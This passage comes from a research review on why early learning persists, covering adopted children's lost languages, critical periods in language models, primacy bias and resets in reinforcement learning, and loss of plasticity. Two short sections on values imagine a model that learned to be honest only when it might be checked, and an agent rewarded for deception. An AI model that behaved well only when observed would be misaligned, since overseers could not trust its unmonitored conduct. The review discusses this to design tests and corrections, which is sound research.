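Studies of real adoptees have found similar traces. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language* (2014), Pierce, Klein and colleagues scanned the brains of girls from China, most of whom had been adopted by French-speaking families at around their first birthday. The girls were now about 13 and spoke only French. When they heard Chinese tones, their brain activity matched that of girls who spoke both languages and differed from that of girls who had never heard Chinese. A follow-up with the same participants,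 *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, used a memory task with French sounds. The adoptees did as well as girls who had only ever spoken French, but their brain activity again looked more like the bilinguals'.

A difference in brain activity may have no practical effect. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) tested for one by teaching Korean sounds to 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea, who would be relearning them, and 29 other Dutch adults. Korean distinguishes three kinds of "t" where Dutch has one comparable sound. At first, the two groups were equally bad at telling the three apart and recognised equally few Korean childhood words. The adoptees then learned the distinction faster over 13 short training sessions in less than two weeks.

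*Enhanced processing of a lost language* reports that the adoptees were no better than other Dutch speakers at judging whether two Korean or Japanese sounds were the same, so their hearing was not generally sharper. They seem to have kept some knowledge of Korean, which became useful only once they started learning it again.

Choi and colleagues also recorded the participants' pronunciation. After the training, Korean listeners identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately than the other group's. The difference was statistically significant across listeners but not across speakers, who varied a lot, so it may not generalise to other adoptees.

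The relearning advantage may also be short-lived. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which adoptees who had been learning Korean for about two years perceived Korean sounds no better than their classmates. Early exposure may not raise the level a learner eventually reaches, even though it speeds up relearning.

Adults can respond to a lost language even without retraining. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) tested 19 young adults who had been adopted from China and grown up in Sweden. They watched a silent film while hearing a series of mostly identical sounds, and an electrode cap recorded how their brains reacted to the occasional different one. Both the adoptees and native Chinese speakers reacted more strongly to a change in Chinese tone than to a change in Swedish vowel, but native Swedish speakers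 did not.

The adoptees' brains also produced an extra rhythm that researchers associate with attention or inhibition. Norrman and colleagues think this means the adoptees were suppressing their old sensitivity to tones, since it is no use in Swedish. If they are right, learning Swedish added something that holds the old response back rather than overwriting it. But the recordings can't rule out that the adoptees were just paying more attention. Calling the sensitivity "irreversible" also goes further than the evidence, because nobody tried to reverse it.

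Researchers disagree about whether these traces depend on age. Hyltenstam, Bylund and colleagues (2009) found in *Dominant-language replacement* that age mattered both for how much of the first language adoptees lost and for how well they learned the second, and they concluded that biological maturation was the better explanation. Norrman and colleagues found no link between age at adoption and sensitivity to tones. In Choi and colleagues' study, people adopted before six months relearned Korean as well as those adopted at 17 months or later. But both of these studies had small samples and could easily have missed a modest effect. Children adopted later have also heard more of their first language, so adoption studies can't separate the effect of age from that of the amount of exposure.

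The findings also differ somewhat on what kind of knowledge survives. In the speech models, it was mostly low-level information about sound. Choi and colleagues describe the adoptees' knowledge as abstract, because it carried over from the "t" sounds in the training to "p" and "k" sounds left out of it. These findings may be compatible. The same cues, the timing and pitch of the voice, separate the three Korean versions of each of these consonants. A listener who had kept a low-level sensitivity to those cues could apply it to new consonants without any abstract knowledge of Korean.

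### Language models without a critical period

If learning alone always produced critical periods, language models would learn a second language less well when they started it late, and would retain a first language better the longer they had practised it. Constantinescu and colleagues tested both predictions on two older kinds of language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using 600 million tokens of text per language. Some models learned English alongside German or Finnish from the start, while others began English only after they had finished training on the first language.

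The models that started English late did as well in it as the models that learned both languages together, or slightly better. In people, late starters do worse. When models were trained on English first and that training then stopped, they quickly forgot almost all of it. Going through each language 48 times instead of six did not keep the models from forgetting the first language or make the second harder to learn.

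A human-like pattern appeared only when the researchers deliberately made the models less plastic. They added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the first language, judged by the Fisher information described in the previous section:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty

A larger λ preserved more of the first language and did more harm to the second. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of learning, but add that this is only weak evidence for a biological clock in humans.

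The late starters may have been helped by beginning the second language with a new optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. If the new optimizer also restarted the learning rate, as commonly happens, these models received the treatment that nearly eliminated the damage from early blur in Pawlak's experiments.

Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found much the same in models that learned from recordings of parents talking to small children. They switched models from Japanese or French to English at ten points, then trained each one on English for 120,000 steps. Models that switched later generally became better at telling English sounds apart. When models learned English first, those that had spent longer on it tended to lose more of it after the switch.

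One result does suggest lasting harm from the first language. None of the models switched from Japanese or French to English became as accurate as a model trained only on English, and the gap was largest when training on the first language had been brief. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the switched models had an extra round of training. The first language may also have persisted in an unusual way, through the later training data as well as the weights. These models learn by predicting labels produced by an earlier version of the model, and the version that labelled the English recordings had been trained only on Japanese or French.

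The two studies conflict with Plantinga and colleagues' findings less than they first seem to, because both measured how well models performed after the switch, not how fast they relearned a lost language. On those tests, the German-to-French models would also have seemed to retain nothing of their first language. Constantinescu and colleagues' results may even show some savings. After the switch away from English, scores fell less on tests that involve some retraining in English than on a grammar test that doesn't. But the experiment had no comparison model that had never seen English, so it can't show how much of the difference came from relearning and how much from ordinary learning.

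### Abstract training that works only when it comes early

Constantinescu and colleagues also tried a wider range of first languages, including the programming language Java. Java was better preparation for English grammar than most human languages, although the scores varied so erratically that this could be chance. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of preparation more carefully. They gave small language models a short exercise with no words. The model reads instructions that add a symbol to the top of a pile or remove the top one, and then it has to list the symbols that are left.

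This exercise used about 1 percent as many tokens as the ordinary text that followed. Models that did it first were later better at answering questions that require several linked facts. The largest gain was 3.9 points on F1, a 0-to-100 score of how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The models were no better at predicting ordinary text, so the usual measure of progress in pretraining would not have shown the benefit.

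Shinnick and colleagues then tried the same exercise at different points in the training of a model with 135 million parameters. It helped most at the start, less partway through, and not at all after pretraining. The early benefit lasted at every later point they tested, through 2.7 billion tokens of text. The exercise had its own optimizer, and trying other learning rates did not make the late version work, so a low learning rate during the exercise probably doesn't explain why it failed.

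The early exercise may have worked because the model had all its language training left to build on it. This would fit the speech models, where the trace was strongest in the layers that the rest of the network relied on. But the late exercise may also have done damage. On an artificial test of following chains of links, models trained on the exercise after learning language did worse than models never trained on it, perhaps because the exercise overwrote something useful. That could explain why the exercise failed at the very end, but it explains the smaller gains partway through less convincingly, because there was plenty of time left to recover.

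The benefit also depended on the details of the exercise. It disappeared when Shinnick and colleagues changed the rule so that the model removed the oldest symbol instead of the newest. Shuffling the trained weights, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of the benefit on the artificial test. So early training gave the model some specific structure that later training used, in addition to putting the weights in a convenient range.

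### Predictions for values

No experiment in this section involved values, and the early training in several of them was useful rather than harmful. If values work in a similar way, though, the results suggest that correction should succeed when the later data rules out what the model learned early. In the table-filling task, early training lost its influence once the later data ruled out every answer but the right one. Suppose a model has learned early to be honest only when someone might check. More examples of honesty in easily checked situations would not help much, because they fit that rule as well as they fit real honesty. The later data would need to include examples of honesty where nobody could check, which fit only real honesty.

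Competition between old and new rules also suggests that learning alone can fix early experience in place. As long as the old rule gives the right answer, the learner makes no errors from which it could develop a better rule. A child who is polite to outsiders only in front of a teacher has a similar problem if only the teacher ever corrects them.

Even after a successful correction, a trace may remain that shows up only during relearning, as with German in the speech models. A savings test for values should compare the corrected model with one that never learned the bad value and, as in the speech experiment, with one that learned and unlearned a different bad value. Without the second comparison, researchers could not tell a trace of that particular value from a general effect of retraining. The savings might be modest, as the 14 percent for German was, and faster relearning would not mean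 that the model returns to the old value on its own.

The trace should be strongest in whatever later learning was built on. For speech, that was the detection of basic sounds. For values it is less clear, but a reasonable guess is the early distinctions that many later judgements depend on, such as whose suffering counts. Someone who grew up with contempt for a group may later reject every hostile opinion they were taught and still be slower to notice when one of its members is hurt. Similarly, a language model could give the right verdict in every case its trainers thought to test and still retain the distinction behind its old verdicts.

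## Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner's own behaviour affects what it learns from, whereas in the experiments on images and languages, researchers chose the training data and its order. A program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. A simulated robot that has only learned to fall over will mostly collect data about falling over. Poor early learning could therefore persist because the agent never has the experiences that would correct it.

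Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed another way early experience can do harm, in which an agent overfits its first experiences (learns their particulars too closely) and learns too little from later ones. They called this "primacy bias", a term from psychology for people's tendency to generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones.

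### The replay buffer and the replay ratio

Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry, called a transition, records a situation, the action the agent took, the reward and the situation that followed. The agent learns from random samples of the buffer, so it can use each experience many times. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates the agent makes for every new step it takes. A high ratio helps the agent learn more from limited experience, but it also means training on the same experiences more often.

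Old transitions get more use than new ones because they have been in the buffer longer. Suppose the buffer keeps everything, and each update draws B transitions at random. With a replay ratio of R, the agent will have trained on transition number i, by step T, about this many times:

R × B × ln(T / i)

After a million steps, the agent has trained on its 1,000th transition about ten times as often as on its 500,000th. Raising R doesn't change that proportion, but it makes the agent train more often on its first experiences while it has few others.

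### Good data that the agent could not use

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case, which they call heavy priming. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million more transitions, the agent still had not recovered. A penalty on large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

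The agent might have failed because it behaved badly and collected useless data. To check, the researchers took another agent that was failing at the same task, this time because it made nine updates per step, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the agent that had collected them. In another task, one agent reached the goal in about 2 percent of its attempts but learned nothing from those successes.

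These experiments are weaker evidence that an agent's age itself matters. Nobody gave an experienced agent 100,000 updates on 100 transitions, so the damage from heavy priming may come from repeated training on a tiny dataset, which ordinarily happens only at the start of training. If so, age would matter only because a young agent has so little data.

### Resetting part of the network

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent forget part of what it has learned:

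1. Train the agent normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. Give the last layers of its networks, or all the layers, new random weights.
3. Keep the replay buffer, and resume normal training on it straight away.
4. Repeat, usually three to ten times in a training run.

They tried this on three standard algorithms. SPR plays Atari games, SAC controls simulated robots from numerical readings of their state, and DrQ controls simulated robots from images. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs have less effect. An Atari score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. The highest possible robot score is 1,000.

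| Algorithm | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, 10 robot tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 robot tasks | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The number of layers reset matters because the early layers of a network often hold general perceptual knowledge. Resetting the whole SPR network noticeably hurt its performance. SAC receives the robot's state as numbers and has less to learn about perception, so its whole network could be reset.

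Performance dropped after every reset, but it usually recovered within a few thousand steps because the agent could relearn from the experience stored in its replay buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting to the original random weights worked as well as using new ones, so the benefit did not come from replacing unlucky starting weights. The first reset usually helped most, and for some tasks it was enough.

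Resets don't help every agent. The next table gives SAC's scores at different replay ratios, with its other settings at their defaults.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets probably hurt performance, although the margins of error overlap. They became useful as the number of updates per step (the replay ratio) rose and agents without resets got worse. The main gain for SAC, from 501 to 656, is measured with each version at its own best settings, so part of it comes from the extra updates that resets made possible.

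### Overfitting or runaway estimates?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming experiment on an easier task and explained the result differently. They collected 1,000 initial transitions, then performed up to 100,000 updates. Many of the primed agents recovered, but it took them a long time, and longer with more priming.

Their explanation depends on how these agents judge actions. A network called the critic estimates Q, the total future reward an action will bring, with distant rewards counting for less. During training, the agent moves each estimate toward

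r + γ Q(next situation, next action)

where r is the reward just received and γ, here 0.99, is the discount on the future. The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates. If it overrates an action the agent has never tried, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions, and nothing in the fixed set of 100 or 1,000 transitions contradicts it.

Rewards in these tasks never exceed 1 per step, so no true value can exceed 100. During priming, the estimates became far too large, even for the situations and actions in the buffer, where ordinary overfitting would have left them accurate. When Hussing and colleagues made the agent stay close to actions it had already tried, the estimates grew much less, which supports their account.

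They then added one line of code that scales the critic's internal features to a fixed length. A primed agent with this change began learning as soon as normal training resumed, without a reset. Across 15 robot tasks, agents with this change did about as well using eight updates per step as agents with resets did using 32.

Runaway estimates also appeared at arbitrary times during ordinary training with 32 updates per step, so they aren't specific to early experience. However, they don't explain everything, because resets still improved agents that had the new scaling. But on difficult tasks with a simulated dog, ordinary agents with resets did no better than random, while agents with scaled features did well even without them. Hussing and colleagues suggest that a reset helps only if the agent has already collected some useful experience.

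How far the result might extend to values depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is a critic learning from its own inflated estimates, it has no obvious counterpart in pretraining, where a language model learns from text written by others. If the problem is that features learned early interfere with later learning, it could occur in almost any network.

### Copying an agent into a fresh network

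Igl and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility from image experiments that had no critic and kept the learning rate constant. In one experiment, they imitated an agent's growing experience by starting with a small share of the training images and gradually adding the rest. The network ended up misclassifying 23.4 percent of new images, compared with 14.8 percent for a network that had the full set throughout. Its accuracy on the training images was almost normal, as in the experiment with wrong labels described earlier.

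Igl and colleagues then trained a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The copy reached normal accuracy on new images, so the damage was in how the first network had arrived at its answers rather than in the answers themselves.

They turned this into a method for reinforcement learning, in which a fresh "student" network periodically learns to imitate the current agent and then replaces it. Agents trained this way generally did better than ordinary ones on a set of video games with new levels at test time. In one game, the improvement appeared only on the new levels, as expected from the image experiments. The method needs no long-term replay buffer because the student learns directly from the old agent.

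### Higher replay ratios

Resets made much more intensive training practical. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used about ten times the usual number of updates per environment step (the replay ratio) and improved results on both Atari games and robot tasks. They reset the networks more often at higher replay ratios. They argue that many updates use up a network's ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data. This links primacy bias to the wider loss of plasticity, which includes units that stop responding.

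The drop in performance after each reset would be dangerous in a real robot. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) avoids these drops by using several agents together. Its method also solved a navigation task that ordinary agents and agents with plain resets failed to learn.

Later designs often need fewer resets or none. *SimBa* (2024) changed the network's architecture, and its agents kept improving without resets as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, although adding resets helped further. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) found that a well-regularized network with 5 million weights and one update per step beat a network with 1 million weights and 15 updates per step, in a fifth of the time. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), another design trains with five updates per step without resets by keeping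 the effective learning rate stable. Severe primacy bias therefore seems to depend on the network's design.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, looked for a similar bias in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model earns a reward when a computer confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a maths problem. The model's "early experience" here is everything it learned before reinforcement learning began.

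They started with a small image network because they could control its whole training history. They pretrained it on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then rewarded it for correct labels. They measured coverage, the share of cases a network gets right at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage in pretrained networks, but not in networks that started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to master the rare classes, though it eventually did.

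The researchers then trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths problems sorted by difficulty. It improved on easy problems and barely improved on hard ones, even when it trained only on those. On a separate set of olympiad problems, the original model solved 68.8 percent at least once in 128 attempts. This fell to 66.4 percent after training on easy problems and rose to 69.9 percent after training on hard ones. After training on hard problems for four times as long, the model solved more of the problems the original had failed to solve, but it could no longer solve some easy ones.

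Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to "lazy" learning, in which a model reuses its existing features and hardly changes them. They approximated each trained model with a formula that assumes its features stay fixed. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the approximation was close, with a divergence of 0.04 to 0.13 (zero would mean identical predictions). For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning changes a model more deeply, but the comparison used publicly released models whose training data also differed.

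Another explanation is that the models rarely tried the right answer. A network pretrained mostly on common classes seldom guesses a rare one, so it seldom gets the reward that would teach it to. A network with random weights guesses more evenly. The problem would then come partly from the data the model generates, unlike in Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment. Training the pretrained network on a fresh network's correct guesses would help to separate these explanations.

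Larger models may be less vulnerable to primacy bias. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, apply the term to ordinary training, without rewards. They first trained simple networks on images with random labels, then on images with mostly correct labels. Small networks stayed worse than networks that had begun with correct labels, even after they had forgotten most of the random ones. The gap almost disappeared in large networks.

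The effect didn't disappear in Harwani and Zheng's language models, which had 100 million to 1 billion weights. Models that spent the first half of training on code, maths, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that trained on English from the start. Harwani and Zheng kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain the gap. But the English-first models saw about 2.3 times as much English in total, which could explain much of it. The larger models also had more data to learn, so the experiment can't show whether size alone would protect a language model.

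Researchers have also reset language models, but to a different starting point. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) periodically resets a model to a running average of its own weights, then resets that average to the model's weights from before reinforcement learning. Its models earned more reward while drifting less from their original behaviour. This method undoes recent learning and protects earlier learning, so it would help preserve values from pretraining, whether good or bad.

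### What resets predict about values

If values behave like the skills in these experiments, good corrective data may not be enough to change a value learned early. A model could receive many clear examples of honesty and learn little from them until its developers undo part of its earlier training. The nearest equivalent for a person might be one of the treatments that have partly reopened sensitive periods in animals, but no treatment can erase a chosen part of what someone has learned and leave their memories intact.

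However, the goal in these experiments never changed. The four-legged robot was rewarded throughout for running, but it never learned to run well. A model with a bad value, by contrast, may be very good at acting on it. Nobody in these studies trained an agent to pursue one goal and then rewarded it for another, so we can't tell from them whether an early goal is as hard to correct as an early lack of skill.

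The remedies also depend on the stored experience being worth keeping. A replay buffer contains the old rewards, so if those rewards favoured deception, an agent would learn to deceive again after every reset. Igl and colleagues' method would have the same problem, because the new network copies what the old one does. To correct a value, developers would have to change the old rewards or answers as well as the weights.

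Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment suggests a way to test the prediction. Researchers could give the same corrective data to a model that learned a bad value early and to a similar model that never learned it. If only the second model acquires the good value, the first model's earlier learning is interfering, and resetting part of that model might work better than adding more of the same data. If neither model acquires it, the corrective data need improving first.

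## Loss of plasticity during long training

Resets can repair agents that learned too much from their first experiences. But long training alone can make a network worse at learning, even when nothing was wrong with its early data. This problem, called loss of plasticity, differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after moving on to new ones. A network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks well, but it gains less from new training.

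A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but still do badly on examples it hasn't seen. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, call the first a loss of trainability and the second a loss of generalizability. Warm-starting mostly damages generalizability.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which used a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. Before each new pair of classes, the researchers reset the weights of the final layer to zero and kept all the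 others.

The tasks were no harder at the end of the series than at the start, so falling accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 percent of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some were worse. The decline appeared at every learning rate shown, with results averaged over 30 runs.

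In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. Forgetting did not cause this decline, because the old classes stayed in the training data. The learning rate returned to its starting value of 0.1 each time new classes arrived. Such restarts nearly eliminated the damage from early blur in Pawlak's experiments, but they did not prevent the decline here.

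Long training lowered the network's accuracy overall, but its accuracy on a class did not correlate with when that class was introduced.

Dohare and colleagues found a more dramatic collapse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every attempt. The task never changed in this second case, but the agent's data still changed with its behaviour.

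### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few units at a time. A unit is one of the small calculators that make up a layer. The method keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

score(new) = 0.99 × score(old) + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

Ordinary training continues, with one addition:

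1. Find the unit with the lowest score, leaving out units that are too new to have proved useful.
2. Give its incoming weights new random values.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.

In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Replacing units one by one also avoids the sudden drop in performance that follows a larger reset in reinforcement learning.

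Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness to stay plastic, but their own results make this doubtful as a general rule. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On a series of digit-recognition tasks, the same penalty only reduced the loss of plasticity.

### Dormant units, large weights, low rank and sharp curvature

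Researchers have proposed several causes, each with a possible remedy. The easiest to understand is dormant units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 tasks in a row, shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task. Up to 25 percent of the units became dormant, and about 60 percent did with Adam, a widely used optimizer. Continual backpropagation addresses this cause directly. Dormancy may matter less for language models, whose units usually respond more smoothly and rarely output exactly zero. In Liu and Mou's language tasks, a similar method that resets dormant units helped little.

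Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each step smaller in proportion. Lyle and colleagues express this as an effective learning rate. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves a network's output unchanged, as is roughly true of many modern designs. The effective rate under plain gradient descent is then

η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. A network's learning rate can therefore fall in effect even if no engineer lowers it.

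Weight decay slows this growth. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models gained more from fine-tuning when they were pretrained with stronger weight decay. Lyle and colleagues go further by scaling each layer's weights back to their original size after every update. They also raise the learning rate again from time to time, which they call re-warming, either on a schedule or when the loss shifts suddenly.

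Lyle and colleagues tested re-warming on a small language-model-style network that learned addition with remainders from a fifth of all possible sums. Such a network typically memorises its examples within a thousand training steps but may take far longer to get unseen sums right, a sudden, delayed improvement known as grokking. Re-warming could trigger this improvement at any point in training. They argue that larger updates let a network replace features that merely memorise, and that the same process can replace features left over from outdated data. The increase in update size has to be temporary so that the network can still settle.

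Another proposed cause is a fall in rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's output. Dohare and colleagues measured the effective rank:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the layer's total activity that lies along pattern i. With 100 equally strong patterns the effective rank is 100, and with one dominant pattern it is close to 1. A layer that has settled on a few patterns for its latest task gives the network fewer to use in learning the next one. On the shuffled digits, Ash and Adams's "shrink and perturb" method, which adds noise to the weights, almost completely prevented the loss of plasticity, even though it left the effective rank lower than ordinary training did.

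High rank doesn't guarantee plasticity either. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by constructing a network that had nearly the highest possible rank but could not make any progress on a particular task. It had useful features for everything except the two inputs the task depended on. A network's plasticity therefore depends partly on what it has to learn next.

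The last cause is curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. For a single weight x with loss ½sx², where s is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. If s is very small, the weight hardly moves. No single learning rate therefore suits a network whose loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others.

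Spectral regularization addresses this by penalising weights that stretch their inputs too strongly in particular directions. In Liu and Mou's language tasks it preserved plasticity where an ordinary penalty on large weights failed. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix W, whenever new data arrive, with the nearest matrix that stretches all directions equally:

W(new) = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

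They proved that moving towards such a matrix limits curvature, reduces dormancy and raises rank. In practice, it worked better than standard resets for image networks, game-playing agents and a small language model, and added less than 1 percent to training time. One change can improve three of the measures, which suggests that they are partly symptoms of the same problem. However, the measures don't explain every loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse with hardly any effect on dormant units, weight size or rank.

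### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models trained on ordinary text. Their models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started the cycle again with new text.

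After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it. The original model was never trained on Vietnamese, so the language was new to each copy. The researchers restarted the optimizer and a short learning rate warm-up with each language, then held the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the results.

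At first, learning other languages generally made Vietnamese easier for the models to learn, but the benefit then began to shrink. The two smallest models started to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights did so after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5 percent before it also started to decline.

These changes are small. The language a model had just trained on often affected its performance in Vietnamese more than the loss of plasticity did. A model also learns best at the onset of this loss, so just past that point it still learns better than it did after its first cycle.

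Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the onset:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of weights makes the decline begin only about 77 percent later. The table shows the formula's results for several model sizes.

| Weights, excluding vocabulary | Tokens before the predicted decline |
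|---|---|
| 314 million (largest tested) | 0.7 trillion |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion |
| 67 billion | 58 trillion |

Llama-3-8B, a widely used open model released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would put it past the point where the formula predicts that loss of plasticity begins. A model with 67 billion weights, the size of the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier, would not reach its predicted onset even with the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon's largest model. If the formula holds, small models with very long training are most at risk. But 67 billion weights is more than 200 times the largest size tested, and the formula already fits some of the smaller models poorly.

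The decline also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it didn't depend on switching abruptly between languages. However, the largest of the three lost its initial gain later, after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

None of the usual explanations for loss of plasticity accounted for the decline. One model's weights kept growing while its Vietnamese results improved, and another's shrank for many cycles after the decline had begun. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became dormant, but a smaller model declined more severely without a comparable rise in dormant units.

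### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights and public copies saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests afterward. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

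The two findings concern different effects, although they seem to agree, since the formula predicts a decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger. The Vietnamese test measures how well a model learns something new, whereas most of the damage in OLMo-1B was to abilities it already had. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. When they added equal amounts of random noise to the weights of small models, those that had trained longest deteriorated most.

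They also worked out how this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the error by σ². It also gives later noise more to disturb, which raises the expected error by 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. The net change in error is

σ(2dγ² − σ)

Learning strong patterns improves the network's performance even after noise disturbs it. Once only patterns weaker than 2dγ² remain to be learned, further training improves performance before the disturbance but worsens it afterward.

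*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the learning rate η and the limit on curvature described above. While η stays constant, curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stop there. When engineers lower η towards the end of pretraining, they raise that limit, and the model can settle into a sharper valley where any later step does more damage.

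Rofin and colleagues were able to separate the length of pretraining from the fall in the learning rate by studying two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose rates stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. The amount SmolLM3-3B forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This is good evidence that the falling rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. It also fits the finding in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models do better after fine-tuning if their rate never fell.

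Training length may still matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their own small models, and the models trained for longer still became more sensitive. But those models also spent more steps at low learning rates, which gave curvature more time to rise.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as *more* plastic, quicker to learn new features and to lose old ones. If so, catastrophic overtraining is almost the opposite of what happened to Dohare and colleagues' image networks. Springer and colleagues' results are less clear-cut, because OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, which was what it was being trained to do. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning protected old abilities but sometimes left the model worse at the new task. The direction of the effect may also depend on the kind of network. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports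 that longer pretraining makes small image networks more stable during fine-tuning but can make language models less stable.

### Gradual change and larger models

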